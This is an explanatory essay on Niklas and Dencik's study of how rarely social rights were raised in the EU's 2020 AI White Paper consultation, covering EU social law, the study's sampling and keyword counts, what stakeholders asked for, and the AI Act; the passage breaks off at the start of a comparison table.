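# "What rights matter?": Niklas and Dencik on social rights in EU artificial intelligence policy

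## What did Niklas and Dencik ask, and what are social rights?

*What rights matter?*, by Jędrzej Niklas and Lina Dencik, is an academic article on the place of social rights in the European Union's debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Social rights include the rights to work, fair working conditions, social security, healthcare and education. The journal Internet Policy Review published the article in September 2021, when Niklas and Dencik were both at Cardiff University. They asked which rights count when the EU makes policy on AI. To find out, they read submissions from companies, trade unions, campaign groups and public bodies to a 2020 public consultation by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

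Niklas and Dencik argue that social rights were marginal in that debate. Participants who raised rights mostly discussed privacy and non-discrimination, and often turned both into design fixes or procedural rules, while the policy itself leaned towards building a European market. Niklas and Dencik think this matters because AI increasingly affects redistribution and economic inequality, the issues that social rights deal with. More broadly, they used the AI debate to see which values people actually invoke, since EU institutions like to present their approach to technology as an expression of "European values".

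### What a social right demands

The definition comes from the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who lectured on the history of citizenship at Cambridge in 1949. In *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays*, Marshall (1950) divided citizenship into three elements and linked each to particular institutions. Civil rights, such as free speech, property and access to justice, depend on the courts. Political rights depend on parliament and local councils. Social rights depend on schools and social services, and range from a modest level of economic security to the right to "share to the full in the social heritage" and live by the standards of one's society.

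Niklas and Dencik adopt this passage and add a second, in which Marshall described a universal right to a real income "not proportionate to the market value" of the claimant. Real income here means services as well as money. A cleaner and a lawyer earn very different wages, but under a free health service they can have the same operation.

Niklas and Dencik emphasise redistribution more than Marshall did. They connect social rights with minimum incomes and progressive taxation, whereas Marshall wrote that the growth of social services was "not primarily a means of equalising incomes" and cared more about equality of status. Their reading sets a demanding test for AI policy, because a government that treated every benefit claimant courteously and accurately would still fail if it paid them all too little to live on.

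Civil and political rights make a different demand on the state. They mainly require it to leave people alone: not to censor them, spy on them or break up their meetings. Social rights usually require it to act and to spend, and sometimes to limit private property or economic freedom. After the Second World War governments put the two groups into separate international treaties, and lawyers have long regarded social rights as the harder group for a court to apply. (It is easier for a judge to order a prisoner's release than to order a parliament to build a hospital.)

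The line is rough, though. Marshall counted legal aid as a social service, even though it is public money that helps people use a civil right, and a ban on unfair dismissal is a social right that costs the treasury very little.

### An uncertain place in the EU

European governments have mostly accepted social rights at home, but the status of these rights in the EU is more ambiguous. The reason goes back to the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957. The treaty contained some social commitments: equal pay for women and men, coordination of paid holidays, and a European Social Fund. The member states also agreed to improve living and working conditions. But as the Greek legal scholar George Katrougalos explained in *The (Dim) Perspectives of the European Social Citizenship* (2007), the plan was for the common market to achieve this by itself, by increasing wealth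 rather than redistributing it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, later read the clause on living standards as a programme of aims, useful mainly for interpreting other laws.

Niklas and Dencik write that the Commission took few practical initiatives on social policy until the 1980s, and that the real change followed a 1989 proposal for a European charter of social rights. The Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, included some of that charter's substance and referred to "fundamental social rights". Katrougalos called most such changes "more rhetorical than substantive".

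Niklas and Dencik describe the result using another of his distinctions. He wrote that European social policy is "market-making" and not "market breaking". If a woman pays pension contributions for ten years in Poland and twenty in Germany, for example, EU rules add the periods together so that she doesn't lose her entitlement by moving. This policy is market-making because it helps workers go where the jobs are and leaves each state to decide how generous its pensions should be. Market-breaking policies, such as a minimum wage or hospital care that is free regardless of income, shield something from supply and demand.

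"Breaking" is a strong word for this, since the market survives. Katrougalos himself described social rights as a breach within capitalism, not of it. He complained that the EU did little of this while its rules on free movement and competition let litigants challenge national social protections.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights changed the law when it became binding in 2009, two years after Katrougalos wrote. *Title IV Solidarity*, as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) reproduces it, includes collective bargaining, protection against unjustified dismissal, working conditions, social security and healthcare. In *The rights' foundations of solidarity*, Menéndez (2003) wrote that the phrase "rights to solidarity" was new in the Charter. He also used it for social rights that appear under other headings, such as education, which comes under "Freedoms".

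Governments disagreed over whether to include these rights in the Charter. Some wanted them as a counterweight to the EU's economic freedoms, while others, especially the British, objected to rights they saw as costly and aspirational. *Principled silence or mere silence on principles?* describes how the negotiators settled the dispute by distinguishing "rights" from "principles". A principle puts a duty on public authorities without giving any individual a matching claim, and the Charter limits what a court can do with it.

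Lock (2019) argues in *Rights and Principles in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* that the social provisions are not all mere principles, and their wording supports him. Every worker "has the right", without qualification, to working conditions that respect health, safety and dignity. For social security, however, the Union only "recognises and respects" an entitlement, under rules laid down by EU and national law.

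The most recent layer is the European Pillar of Social Rights, which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission proclaimed in Gothenburg on 17 November 2017. It has 20 principles on equal opportunities and access to work, fair working conditions, and social protection. Nobody can sue on it, and Regulating for Globalization's *The European Social Pillar* (2017) quotes Commission staff as writing at the time that its contents were "not directly enforceable" and needed further action or legislation. Agence Europe's *European Pillar of Social Rights adopted* reported that governments had the preamble reworded to stress this. The Pillar still guides policy, and the Commission reviewed it in a new communication in July 2026 (Cuomo 2026, *Diritti sociali UE*).

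In EU law, social rights are fundamental rights. The Charter includes them alongside privacy and free expression, though some of them are weaker in court. A charity that urged the Commission to protect "fundamental rights" was therefore, in law, also asking it to protect fair working conditions, whether or not anyone at the charity had these in mind. When Niklas and Dencik contrast "human rights" with social rights, as they often do, they are describing how people talk about rights. They explain that they approach rights as "discursive and sociological rather than legal phenomena".

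### Why AI bears on these rights

In a later post for a London School of Economics blog, Niklas gave the example of the British retailer Tesco, which had staff wear electronic armbands that tracked their movements and productivity and monitored their breaks. This is a simple case of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, assess or discipline workers. Privacy law can restrict the data an employer collects in this way, but how the employer uses that data to set the pace of work and the length of breaks is a question about working conditions.

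Armbands like these don't need very advanced AI, which may be why Niklas and Dencik prefer the broader term "optimisation technologies" for data-driven systems that prioritise technical performance and low cost.

For welfare, Niklas pointed to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting possible welfare fraud, which was controversial enough to end up in court. A household's income can depend on whether such a system flags it. The article also cites Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, who found that governments often introduced digital welfare systems along with spending cuts, reduced services and new conditions on claimants' behaviour. They could present the software as a technical matter and avoid much of the public argument that a change in welfare policy normally provokes.

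There are two kinds of remedy in cases like these. A procedural safeguard is a rule about how someone makes a decision, such as a requirement that the agency explain it, that a human review it, or that the claimant be allowed to contest it. A distributive measure is a rule or budget decision about who gets what, such as a benefit level, a wage floor or the funding of a service.

American welfare law illustrates the gap between them. In the 1960s the legal scholar Charles Reich argued for treating welfare benefits as a "new property", which would give claimants procedural protection before an agency withdrew their benefits. Katrougalos quotes Nancy Fraser and Linda Gordon's verdict on this approach, which was that the poor won a right to a hearing but "no right to be lifted out of poverty".

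Fair procedure and social rights overlap. If human review catches wrongful refusals of benefits, money reaches people who would otherwise have gone without, and international lawyers consider fair procedure part of what social rights require of a state. Niklas and Dencik accept this, but they object to a debate that stops at procedure.

### The White Paper and the order of events

Niklas and Dencik studied the consultation on the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission uses white papers to propose policy options before it drafts a law, and this one had two parts.

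The "ecosystem of excellence" was about funding AI and encouraging its use. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion of AI investment a year over the following decade, support research centres and small firms, and train people in the skills AI requires. It also wanted hospitals and public administrations to start using AI quickly, so public services appeared in this half of the plan largely as customers for the technology.

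The "ecosystem of trust" was about regulating risk. New duties would apply only to "high-risk" applications, which would normally have to be both in a risky sector and put to a risky use within it. Healthcare might be a risky sector, for example, but a hospital's appointment scheduler would not usually be a risky use. Developers and users of high-risk systems would face requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight.

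The White Paper's wording fits the article's thesis well. The words "social rights" occur once, in a sentence about how AI can benefit them. When the Commission listed the fundamental rights that AI might breach, it named free expression, assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, data protection, private life, fair trial and consumer protection, but not working conditions, social security or healthcare.

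One passage fits it less well, and Niklas and Dencik leave that passage out of their summary of the White Paper. The Commission proposed that AI used in recruitment, or in any situation affecting workers' rights, should always count as high-risk, whatever the sector. This gave work a special place in the plan, but these uses would have faced only the same requirements on data, documentation and oversight as other high-risk AI. The Commission treated welfare similarly. As an example of human oversight, it suggested that only a human might be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits. This procedural safeguard may be valuable, but it does not affect how much the benefit pays or who qualifies for it.

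The Commission published the White Paper on 19 February 2020 and took responses until 14 June. Niklas and Dencik submitted their article in November 2020, and the journal accepted it on 31 March 2021. Three weeks later, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which grew out of the White Paper. The article came out on 30 September.

The consultation responses that Niklas and Dencik analysed were about a set of options, and came ten months before the Commission published an official legal text. The published version of the paper mentions the draft law in passing, and Niklas later described the research as a study of consultations on "the EU's draft AI legislation", but strictly there was no draft when people responded.

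## How did they study the consultation, and what do the numbers show?

The consultation on the White Paper drew 1,215 contributions. Respondents could fill in the Commission's online questionnaire, upload a document such as a position paper, or do both. Niklas and Dencik ran a keyword search over the questionnaire answers and closely read submissions from 74 organisations.

### The 74 organisations

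Niklas and Dencik left out the 406 contributions from individual citizens, a third of the total, because they wanted to compare organised interests. They also left out the 72 respondents in the category "others". They drew a purposive sample from the rest, choosing cases for what they could learn from them rather than at random. They looked for a diverse group within each type of actor and gave priority to organisations that had attached opinions or reports. They also selected for relevance to social rights, judged by an initial keyword search.

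| Type of organisation | Contributions | Analysed | Share analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 222 | 15 | 7% |
| Research organisations | 152 | 15 | 10% |
| NGOs | 138 | 12 | 9% |
| Business associations | 130 | 12 | 9% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 10 | 14% |
| Trade unions | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| All six types | 737 | 74 | 10% |

A trade union was more than six times as likely as a company to end up in the sample. This was reasonable, because reading a tenth of the submissions from every group would have given Niklas and Dencik only two union papers, too few to describe how unions talk about AI. But totals for the whole sample give unions far more weight than they had in the consultation, where they made up 3% of these organisations.

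Niklas and Dencik also read four opinions by European agencies, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The opinions were part of the wider debate on the White Paper but not part of the consultation.

### Coding for political language

The close reading followed a standard method, thematic analysis, with the help of NVivo, a program for labelling passages of text. Niklas and Dencik first read through the material and noted the prominent ideas. From this reading and from earlier research they drew up a list of codes, which they attached to sentences or longer passages. They then sorted the codes into four groups:

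- social rights and policies, including public services, employment and welfare administration
- human rights and justice, including discrimination, privacy, due process and transparency
- narratives about AI, whether beneficial or critical
- approaches to European AI policy, including critiques, recommendations and approval

Finally they wrote a summary for each type of actor and compared the summaries.

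The first two groups overlap. For example, an objection that hiring software rejects older applicants is about both employment and discrimination. Niklas and Dencik don't explain how they coded such passages, or whether a second person checked the coding. They name only the organisations they cite, so an outsider would struggle to reproduce their counts.

Niklas and Dencik's decision to treat rights as political language rather than legal norms affects the results more. Suppose a union complained that software was timing its members' toilet breaks, but never used the word "right". A lawyer could still connect the complaint with the Charter's right to fair working conditions. Niklas and Dencik treat the word's absence as a finding, but it doesn't show that the union didn't care about working conditions.

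### The keyword counts

The search of the questionnaire answers produced these counts, among others:

| Keyword | Count |
|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | 249 |
| Privacy | 226 |
| Human rights | 217 |
| Discrimination | 196 |
| Healthcare | 129 |
| Education | 108 |
| Workers | 49 |
| Collective bargaining | 4 |
| Labour rights, workers' rights | 2 |
| Social rights, social and economic rights, welfare rights | 1 |
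| Social security, social protection | 1 |

The two general terms, "fundamental rights" and "human rights", have 466 mentions between them. Labour rights, collective bargaining and social rights have seven.

Some of this contrast comes from the choice of words. "Social rights" is the name of a whole category, while "privacy" and "discrimination" are subjects. People can object to facial recognition at length without ever writing "civil and political rights", and Niklas and Dencik give no count for that phrase. A fairer comparison sets subject against subject. Privacy is still ahead, but healthcare has more than half as many mentions and education nearly half. What the answers lacked, on these two subjects, was the language of rights. Social security is different, because there the subject itself was almost absent. ("Welfare" and "housing" had eight mentions each.)

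Niklas and Dencik suggest that many mentions of healthcare and education may reflect an interest in medical innovation and AI skills, so the counts don't prove that respondents were worried about access to these services. For example, AmCham EU's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the completed questionnaire of the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union, recommends "upskilling and reskilling schemes to help workers adapt" to new AI technologies. A keyword search would count this under "workers" in the same way as a demand that every worker have a right to training.

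Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the same consultation for the Commission and counted 6,667 answers to 18 free-text questions. That is about 370 answers per question, so most contributors left a typical question blank. If both teams worked from the same text, even "privacy" came up only about once in every thirty answers.

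Language is a more serious problem. The European Commission reported that feedback arrived in all EU languages, but Niklas and Dencik list their keywords in English and do not mention translating the keywords or the answers. If they searched only in English, they missed French respondents who wrote "droits sociaux" but caught those who wrote "discrimination", which is spelled the same in both languages. The search would then have made social rights look rarer, relative to discrimination, than they were. I doubt this could explain the whole gap of 196 to 1, but measuring the effect would require running the search again. The close reading is less affected, since the article cites submissions in French, German and Swedish.

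### The counts from the close reading

Niklas and Dencik found explicit references to social rights in 15 of the submissions they analysed, while more than 40 mentioned data protection and non-discrimination. Various organisations discussed the use of AI in social security, healthcare or education, but only six submissions linked these services to rights. The figure of six is better evidence that a rights framing was missing than anything in the keyword table, because Niklas and Dencik had read the relevant passages.

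Fifteen out of 74 is about a fifth, but that share is probably too high for the whole consultation. Unions made up ten of the 74 organisations but only 22 of the 737 that took part. If all ten were among the 15 (the article has no breakdown by type), the other 64 organisations would account for only five, or 8%. Applying those rates to the unions and other organisations in the full consultation gives roughly 78 out of 737, or 11%.

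This correction adjusts only for the extra weight given to unions. It can't undo the selection within each type, where Niklas and Dencik chose organisations for their relevance to social rights and preferred those with long attachments, which had more room to mention social rights. This selection strengthens their claim that social rights were marginal, because it favoured references to social rights and they still found far fewer of them than references to data protection and non-discrimination. It also means the sample can't be used to estimate how common references to social rights were among all respondents, and Niklas and Dencik don't offer such an estimate.

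The comparison between 15 and 40 also has a weakness. A submission counted towards the 15 only if it referred explicitly to social rights, whereas a mention of data protection or non-discrimination seems to have been enough to count towards the 40. The two groups also overlap, because several of the 15 discussed social rights only in terms of non-discrimination.

Generalising from the consultation to all European organisations would be even harder. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used a much larger part of the same consultation. They analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU, after removing private citizens, non-EU bodies and 460 responses that did not identify the respondent. They saw no serious imbalance between types of actor or countries, apart from a large contingent based in Belgium, but they were cautious about generalising beyond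 the participants because nobody knows the full population of organisations with a stake in AI policy.

Later consultations have had the same problem. In one about the AI Act's definitions and bans, industry organisations and AI providers and deployers made up over 47% of respondents and ordinary citizens under 6%, according to a report by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS, 2025). In the 2020 consultation, companies and business associations sent 29% of contributions and citizens sent 33%.

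### A second reading of the position papers

The analysis by Renda and colleagues is a useful check because they had no particular interest in social rights. They reviewed 408 position papers from the consultation and recorded up to three main arguments from each, without choosing topics in advance. The most common argument, in at least 74 papers, was that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement. At least 42 papers stressed fundamental rights. Discrimination and bias came up in 21, societal impacts in 18 and data protection in 15. Social rights do not appear among the main arguments in their published summary.

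They put "at least" before all these numbers because they recorded no more than three points from each paper, even if the organisation felt strongly about a fourth. They also listed rarer arguments in a separate spreadsheet, and "societal impacts" may include some concerns about work or welfare. Still, the order is the one Niklas and Dencik found, with rights in general first, then discrimination and data protection, and social rights too rare to list.

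The two studies give different impressions of how prominent rights were in the consultation. Niklas and Dencik describe references to human and fundamental rights as very prominent, but in the larger set only about one paper in ten (42) made them a main argument, and NGOs wrote at least 16 of those. The measures differ, since an organisation can mention rights in passing. Still, a reader who knew only the sample of 74 might overestimate how much the consultation was about rights of any kind.

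Renda and colleagues also sometimes discussed a social issue in their own work without treating it as a matter of social rights. In an annex on AI risks, they placed workplace surveillance under a heading that begins with "fair and just working conditions", but described the danger as one to privacy and non-discrimination. They described SyRI, the Dutch welfare fraud system, in the same way. But for software that allocates shifts and tasks, they did name the right to collective bargaining.

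### How the questionnaire steered the answers

Niklas and Dencik acknowledge that standardised questionnaires shape how people define a problem. They write that this one gave limited scope for raising human rights and did not overtly refer to social rights. The form that AmCham EU completed supports their description. In the form's introduction, the Commission named the risks of AI as discrimination, opaque decisions, intrusion into private life and threats to safety, and mentioned workers only as people whom AI would help to protect.

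The main question about risks asked respondents to rate six concerns from 1 to 5. Discrimination was one of the six. Another was that AI "may breach fundamental rights", with human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and workers' rights as examples. Workers' rights are social rights, so the question touched on the subject, but respondents couldn't rate them separately. A union worried about dismissals and a civil liberties group worried about facial recognition would both have rated this concern 5.

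The ratings therefore can't show which rights mattered to whom. Tallberg and colleagues averaged the six concerns and found businesses less worried (3.92) than NGOs (4.60), but the average doesn't separate concern about privacy from concern about pay or working hours.

The Commission then asked how important various legal requirements were. The options were the White Paper's requirements for high-risk AI, plus clear rules on safety and liability. None was a distributive measure, so a respondent who thought the right response to automation was a higher unemployment benefit could not select it.

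The consultation also had open boxes, but nearly all were limited to 500 characters, or roughly 75 words. One was for any other concerns about AI "that are not mentioned above". Taken literally, this excluded workers' rights, which the Commission had just mentioned. That might explain part of the low count, but it can't explain much of it, because respondents wrote "privacy" and "discrimination" hundreds of times even though the Commission had just mentioned those too.

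The limit didn't apply to uploaded documents either. Any organisation that wanted to write about social security could attach a file of up to one megabyte at the end of the form, enough for a long position paper.

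## Who spoke up for social rights, and why did so few?

Most of the organisations that raised social rights in the consultation deal with work or welfare every day: trade unions, disability groups, and bodies that run health insurance or social security. Unions made the strongest demands, but even they mostly asked for a say in how employers use AI, and only occasionally for money.

### What each group asked for

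All ten unions in the sample warned about surveillance. One of the most detailed accounts is industriAll Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy brief by a federation of manufacturing unions, published a year before the White Paper. Supervision used to be expensive because one manager could watch only a few people at a time. With machine learning, an employer can check everyone's speed and compliance all day. IndustriAll wanted employers to agree with unions or works councils (elected bodies that represent a company's employees) on what data to collect, how to measure work and what performance to require. It also wanted works councils to have the means to hire software engineers for these talks.

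IndustriAll argued that giving a human the final say over dismissals may achieve little. It reasoned that managers will be blamed for a bad decision if they overrode the software but not if they followed it, so they will nearly always follow it. A worker who wants to object will then find that nobody can explain the reasons. IndustriAll proposed banning any machine-learning system that makes decisions about workers unless someone can explain its results. This was stricter than requiring human oversight, one of the White Paper's main requirements.

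UNI Europa, which represents service workers, wrote in its submission that "negotiating the algorithm should become a real practice". UNI Europa (2019) had already built its position on AI around collective bargaining over data, training and a fair transition. The day after the White Paper appeared, Roethig (2020) complained on the federation's behalf in *Commission's AI policy* that the Commission had not recognised the importance of social dialogue (talks between employers and unions). UGICT, a French union for engineers, managers and technicians, wanted AI risk assessments to include working conditions. It also wanted technology workers to have the right to know what they are building and to contest its harmful uses.

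Digital rights groups concentrated on controls over the systems themselves. Chander (2020) wrote *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. She asked for public human rights impact assessments throughout a system's development, and for outright bans on some uses, including predictive policing and any system that decides by itself who gets social security. In its *Submission to the Consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), Access Now argued that anyone who wants to use AI should have to show that it doesn't violate human rights. It also called for public registers of the systems governments use, and for authorities to compare AI with other solutions before buying it.

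Companies tended to treat rights as a matter of removing bias. Google's summary of its submission, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, described internal reviews to avoid bias, test for safety and protect privacy. For high-risk applications that existing regulation didn't cover, Google favoured guidance that would let companies assess themselves. In the full submission, quoted by Insurance Journal (2020), it said that any new rules should "build on existing legislation". Niklas and Dencik quote another passage, in which Google listed its methods against discrimination: a diverse workforce, checks on training data, and training models to remove bias. These methods might stop hiring software from rejecting women, but they don't affect what the job pays.

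Health and social security bodies were more enthusiastic about AI than the unions, and some were also more explicit about social rights. AIM, an international association of non-profit health insurers, described an "enormous potential" for AI in healthcare in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but called for a legal framework with binding ethical guidelines. It also wrote that AI should not harm the social rights in the European Pillar of Social Rights. REIF, which represents French social security institutions in Brussels, thought AI could improve decisions and wanted the Commission to classify all of social security as high-risk.

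The European Public Health Alliance (EPHA) saw a similar mix of benefits and risks. It suggested linking homeless people's records across welfare and health services, so that researchers could see which services homeless people use and predict what they will need. SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, also linked government records. EPHA itself warned that machine-generated decisions could worsen existing health inequalities.

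The Irish government mostly stressed better services. It wrote that AI diagnosis "will improve living standards and quality of life", which Niklas and Dencik count among the references to social rights. This is a weak example, because a government can promise better diagnosis without giving any patient a right to it.

### From social concerns to procedures

Niklas and Dencik conclude that participants mostly treated social concerns as problems of discrimination or procedure. The European Disability Forum, for example, feared that AI used to plan transport would ignore how disabled people travel. Correcting this would make buses work as well for wheelchair users as for everyone else, but if the city ran only one bus a day, everyone would still have poor service.

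AlgorithmWatch's *Submission on the European Commission's "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) makes the same move. The German organisation asked the Commission to put "equal access to resources" at the core of any AI strategy, alongside individual rights and non-discrimination, and in the same sentence "consequently" called for rigorous transparency mechanisms. Transparency can reveal unequal access, but correcting it also takes money.

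Digital rights groups did notice economic inequality. Chander wrote about harm to whole communities, welfare systems whose errors can have severe financial consequences, and discrimination based on a person's finances, which existing law did not cover. Access Now wanted experts on poverty, social welfare and labour rights to help decide where AI investment should go. But the groups mainly proposed assessments, registers and bans, so the pattern Niklas and Dencik describe is stronger in the proposed remedies than in the problems the groups identified.

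This description fits the unions less well. A rule requiring an employer to reach agreement with a works council is procedural in form. But if the council can refuse a target of 100 parcels an hour, the rule also affects how hard people work and how much the employer gains from their effort. Collective bargaining is itself a social right under the Charter. Grouping such demands with transparency rules understates what they could change.

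### Demands about money and control

A few submissions called for distributive measures. IndustriAll Europe supported a "European transition fund" for workers and regions that lose out from AI and the digitalisation of industry. The federation was backing a demand by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, though Niklas and Dencik present it as industriAll's own. IndustriAll's brief gives no figure for the fund and doesn't specify who would pay into it.

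IndustriAll also wanted a rule requiring companies to grant others non-exclusive licences to machine data. It argued that collecting such data costs almost nothing, and that the data contains workers' professional experience, which a data monopolist would capture for itself. This is a distributive argument, although other companies would gain most directly from the licences.

The mention of basic income came from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in California. Niklas and Dencik quote it as calling for "transferable benefits" and more support for people facing changes in the labour market, "like universal basic income and adaptive social safety nets". The original is more tentative. Stanford HAI (2020) wrote that the EU "could" provide such benefits and support, and referred to basic income as one of the ideas that some member states had "begun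 testing", without recommending that the EU adopt it.

The European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU) asked for public control over investment. It wanted broader social and environmental objectives to guide research, so that the private sector would not simply set the priorities. It also wanted public services to control how they introduce AI and to invest in it without being led by private companies. By contrast, the European Commission had said in its White Paper that it was essential to involve the private sector fully in "setting the research and innovation agenda".

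EPSU had some support from the digital rights side. The questionnaire asked respondents to rate the importance of six proposed actions from 1 to 5. In *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the EDRi network gave the lowest score to both partnership with the private sector and promoting AI in the public sector.

Apart from Stanford's reference to basic income, none of the demands Niklas and Dencik quote concerns the level of a benefit or wage.

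### Why so few?

Niklas and Dencik offer several explanations but do not test them. Testing them would have required asking the organisations about their choices, because the submissions do not show what the organisations considered including but left out.

Their broadest explanation is that the EU gave priority to building a market. The European Commission justified a common approach to AI partly by the need to avoid "the fragmentation of the single market". ETUC (2020) observed that most of the EU's digital initiatives aimed to deepen the internal market. Access Now complained that in the White Paper, the Commission seemed to value trust mainly because a lack of it was slowing the uptake of AI.

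This explains the Commission's agenda better than it explains the responses. Several campaign groups rejected the market framing but did not turn to social rights instead. The Commission itself discussed AI's effects on jobs and on workers' physical and mental health in a January 2020 paper on social policy, and it raised workplace surveillance and algorithmic management in its March 2021 action plan for the Pillar. Both documents, which Niklas and Dencik cite, suggest that the Commission was partly dealing with these subjects outside its AI policy.

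Niklas and Dencik take another explanation from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. In her account, liberal states usually fund research while leaving scientists largely free to direct it, and then regulate the risks before products reach the market. The White Paper's two "ecosystems" follow this division. A debate organised this way can cover research budgets and dangerous products, but leaves little room for questions about benefit levels.

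This helps explain why organisations that cared about welfare wrote as they did. REIF based its request on the importance of social security "in the life of all Europeans", which is close to an argument from social rights. But it asked for a high-risk classification, which would have brought requirements like those listed in the questionnaire, such as documentation and human oversight.

Niklas and Dencik also point to the civil society groups that respond to technology consultations, many of which specialise in technology and individual freedoms and may know little about welfare or employment. This explains well why digital rights groups emphasised privacy and bias. Access Now seems to have seen the gap too, since it asked for outside experts on poverty and labour. But this specialisation doesn't explain why anti-poverty groups and welfare charities were not more prominent. They may have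 lacked staff or technical knowledge, or may not have thought an AI consultation concerned them.

Niklas and Dencik say little about a rival explanation, that the EU has limited legal powers over social policy. It can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the two most relevant articles are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Article 114 gives the EU a broad power to harmonise national laws to make the internal market work, and governments can use it by majority vote. But it excludes taxation and provisions on "the rights and interests of employed persons".

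Article 153, on social policy, allows the EU to set minimum standards on matters such as working conditions, health and safety, and informing and consulting workers. Every government must agree to laws on workers' social security or protection against dismissal. Member states keep the right to define the fundamental principles of their social security systems, and the article does not apply to pay or the right to strike.

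The minutes of a March 2021 meeting on the metal industry show these limits coming up in an argument about platform workers, who get jobs through apps (European Commission, 2021). A Finnish employers' representative said that the Commission would intrude on national powers if it proposed how to classify these workers. A Swedish trade unionist thought that collective bargaining should be enough to deal with platform work. Even an organisation that cares deeply about working conditions may therefore prefer to settle them nationally.

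The EU's limited powers are the best available explanation for why so few respondents called for distributive measures. An organisation that wanted higher unemployment benefits had little reason to ask the Commission, which could not have set them. But these limits don't explain why so few respondents discussed working conditions, on which the EU had been legislating for decades. They also didn't rule out every distributive measure, since the EU can spend money as well as make laws. A transition fund, for example, would have resembled the existing European Social Fund.

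The keyword counts only partly fit this explanation. Healthcare and education came up more often than workers did, even though the EU treaties leave most decisions in those two areas to national governments.

The legal explanation also overlaps with the market one, because national governments wrote the treaties and chose to share power over the market while keeping most welfare policy for themselves. But the two explanations support different conclusions about "European values". If the silence on social rights in the consultation reflects political priorities, it is evidence that these rights matter less in Europe than the EU's rhetoric suggests. If it reflects the division of powers, Europeans may care about them just as much but take their demands to national parliaments.

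### Can rights redistribute?

Niklas and Dencik draw on both sides of the dispute over whether redistribution would have followed if more organisations had demanded social rights.

On one side, Niklas and Dencik cite two American legal scholars, Amy Kapczynski and Alicia Ely Yamin. Both argue that social rights can challenge market arrangements in a way that a narrow conception of human rights cannot. Kapczynski says these rights can support "claims to public prerogatives and infrastructures". Medicines, the subject of her article, illustrate the difference. If a court orders a health service to buy an expensive drug for one patient, that patient benefits and the manufacturer receives its full price. A right to health that also allowed the state to lower the price would change the market for everyone. Niklas and Dencik take from Yamin the point that social rights change the position of people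 who rely on public services. Someone with a right to healthcare can argue about the health budget as a person with a claim to care rather than as someone asking for a favour.

The historian Samuel Moyn is more doubtful. He argues that redistribution also depends on taxation, institutions, and control over infrastructure and public money. Social rights can guarantee everyone a minimum, but they don't limit the gap between rich and poor. If AI doubled the income of the richest tenth of a country while everyone else's stayed the same, the country would be much less equal, but most social rights would be intact as long as the poorest could still afford the essentials.

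Moyn and Kapczynski disagree about how far the language of rights can help build support for changes in markets and budgets. Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Moyn doesn't claim that social rights are useless and Kapczynski doesn't think that rights are enforced automatically.

Niklas and Dencik end up closer to Moyn. They defend social rights as a way to widen the debate, but conclude that redistribution and equality may require structural changes "not easily captured by rights-based approaches". This is an odd conclusion for an article about the neglect of social rights, though it makes more sense if the neglect is mainly a symptom. More discussion of social rights would at least have raised the question of who gets what, even if rights alone could not settle it.

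Dencik develops this doubt in *'Rescuing' data justice?* (2025). Data justice is a field of research on how the collection and use of data affect social inequality. Dencik argues that policymakers, companies and much of civil society in Europe have reduced it to individual concerns, such as each person's rights over their own data, and to a search for better products and a better-regulated market. She borrows the idea of a rescue from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wanted to apply justice to relations between people generally, not only to the rules of public institutions.

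One of the main objections to individual data rights comes from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data is about relationships. If nine warehouse workers agree to let their employer track them and a tenth refuses, the employer can still use data from the nine to set a target that the tenth must meet, so withholding consent doesn't protect the tenth worker. IndustriAll had already proposed in 2019 that workers should be able to consent to such data processing only collectively.

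In 2021, Niklas and Dencik criticised AI policy for neglecting distribution. In the 2025 paper, Dencik draws on feminist thinkers, including Iris Marion Young, who thought that theories of justice paid too much attention to distribution and too little to the structures that shape people's choices. The 2025 paper therefore puts more emphasis on who makes decisions about technology.

Her most concrete evidence comes from the workplace. She cites research suggesting that employees cope better with data-driven management where they have works councils or a legal right to share in company decisions, and she describes unions that are putting more effort into organising than into data rights. She also acknowledges that human rights can be effective. Dutch campaigners used them in court to stop SyRI, although the ruling was based on privacy and did not change benefit levels.

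Collective power of this kind still depends on rights. A German works council can negotiate over monitoring software because a statute entitles it to, so the argument is stronger against purely individual rights than against rights in general. It also applies more easily to employees than to people who live on benefits, who have no works council. Dencik does not describe what an equivalent for them would look like.

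## Did social rights fare better in the AI Act and the laws that followed?

Social rights fared better in the AI Act than in the White Paper consultation, mostly because the Act gives workers and benefit claimants some new procedural safeguards. Later EU law went further for people who find work through apps, but benefit claimants have seen no similar advance.

None of this can prove Niklas and Dencik right or wrong, because they studied the debate before the draft. Their article came out after the proposal and the impact assessment, and there is no known evidence that it influenced the amendments that followed or any other part of the Act.

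### From the proposal to the Act

The proposal already went further than the White Paper. It listed workers' rights among the fundamental rights that AI might harm, and it cited a right to social protection as one reason to treat benefit systems as high-risk. Both references were in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties. The adopted Act kept both references and added the right to education to the list.

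The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then changed several of the binding provisions.

| Subject | Proposal (2021) | Adopted Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
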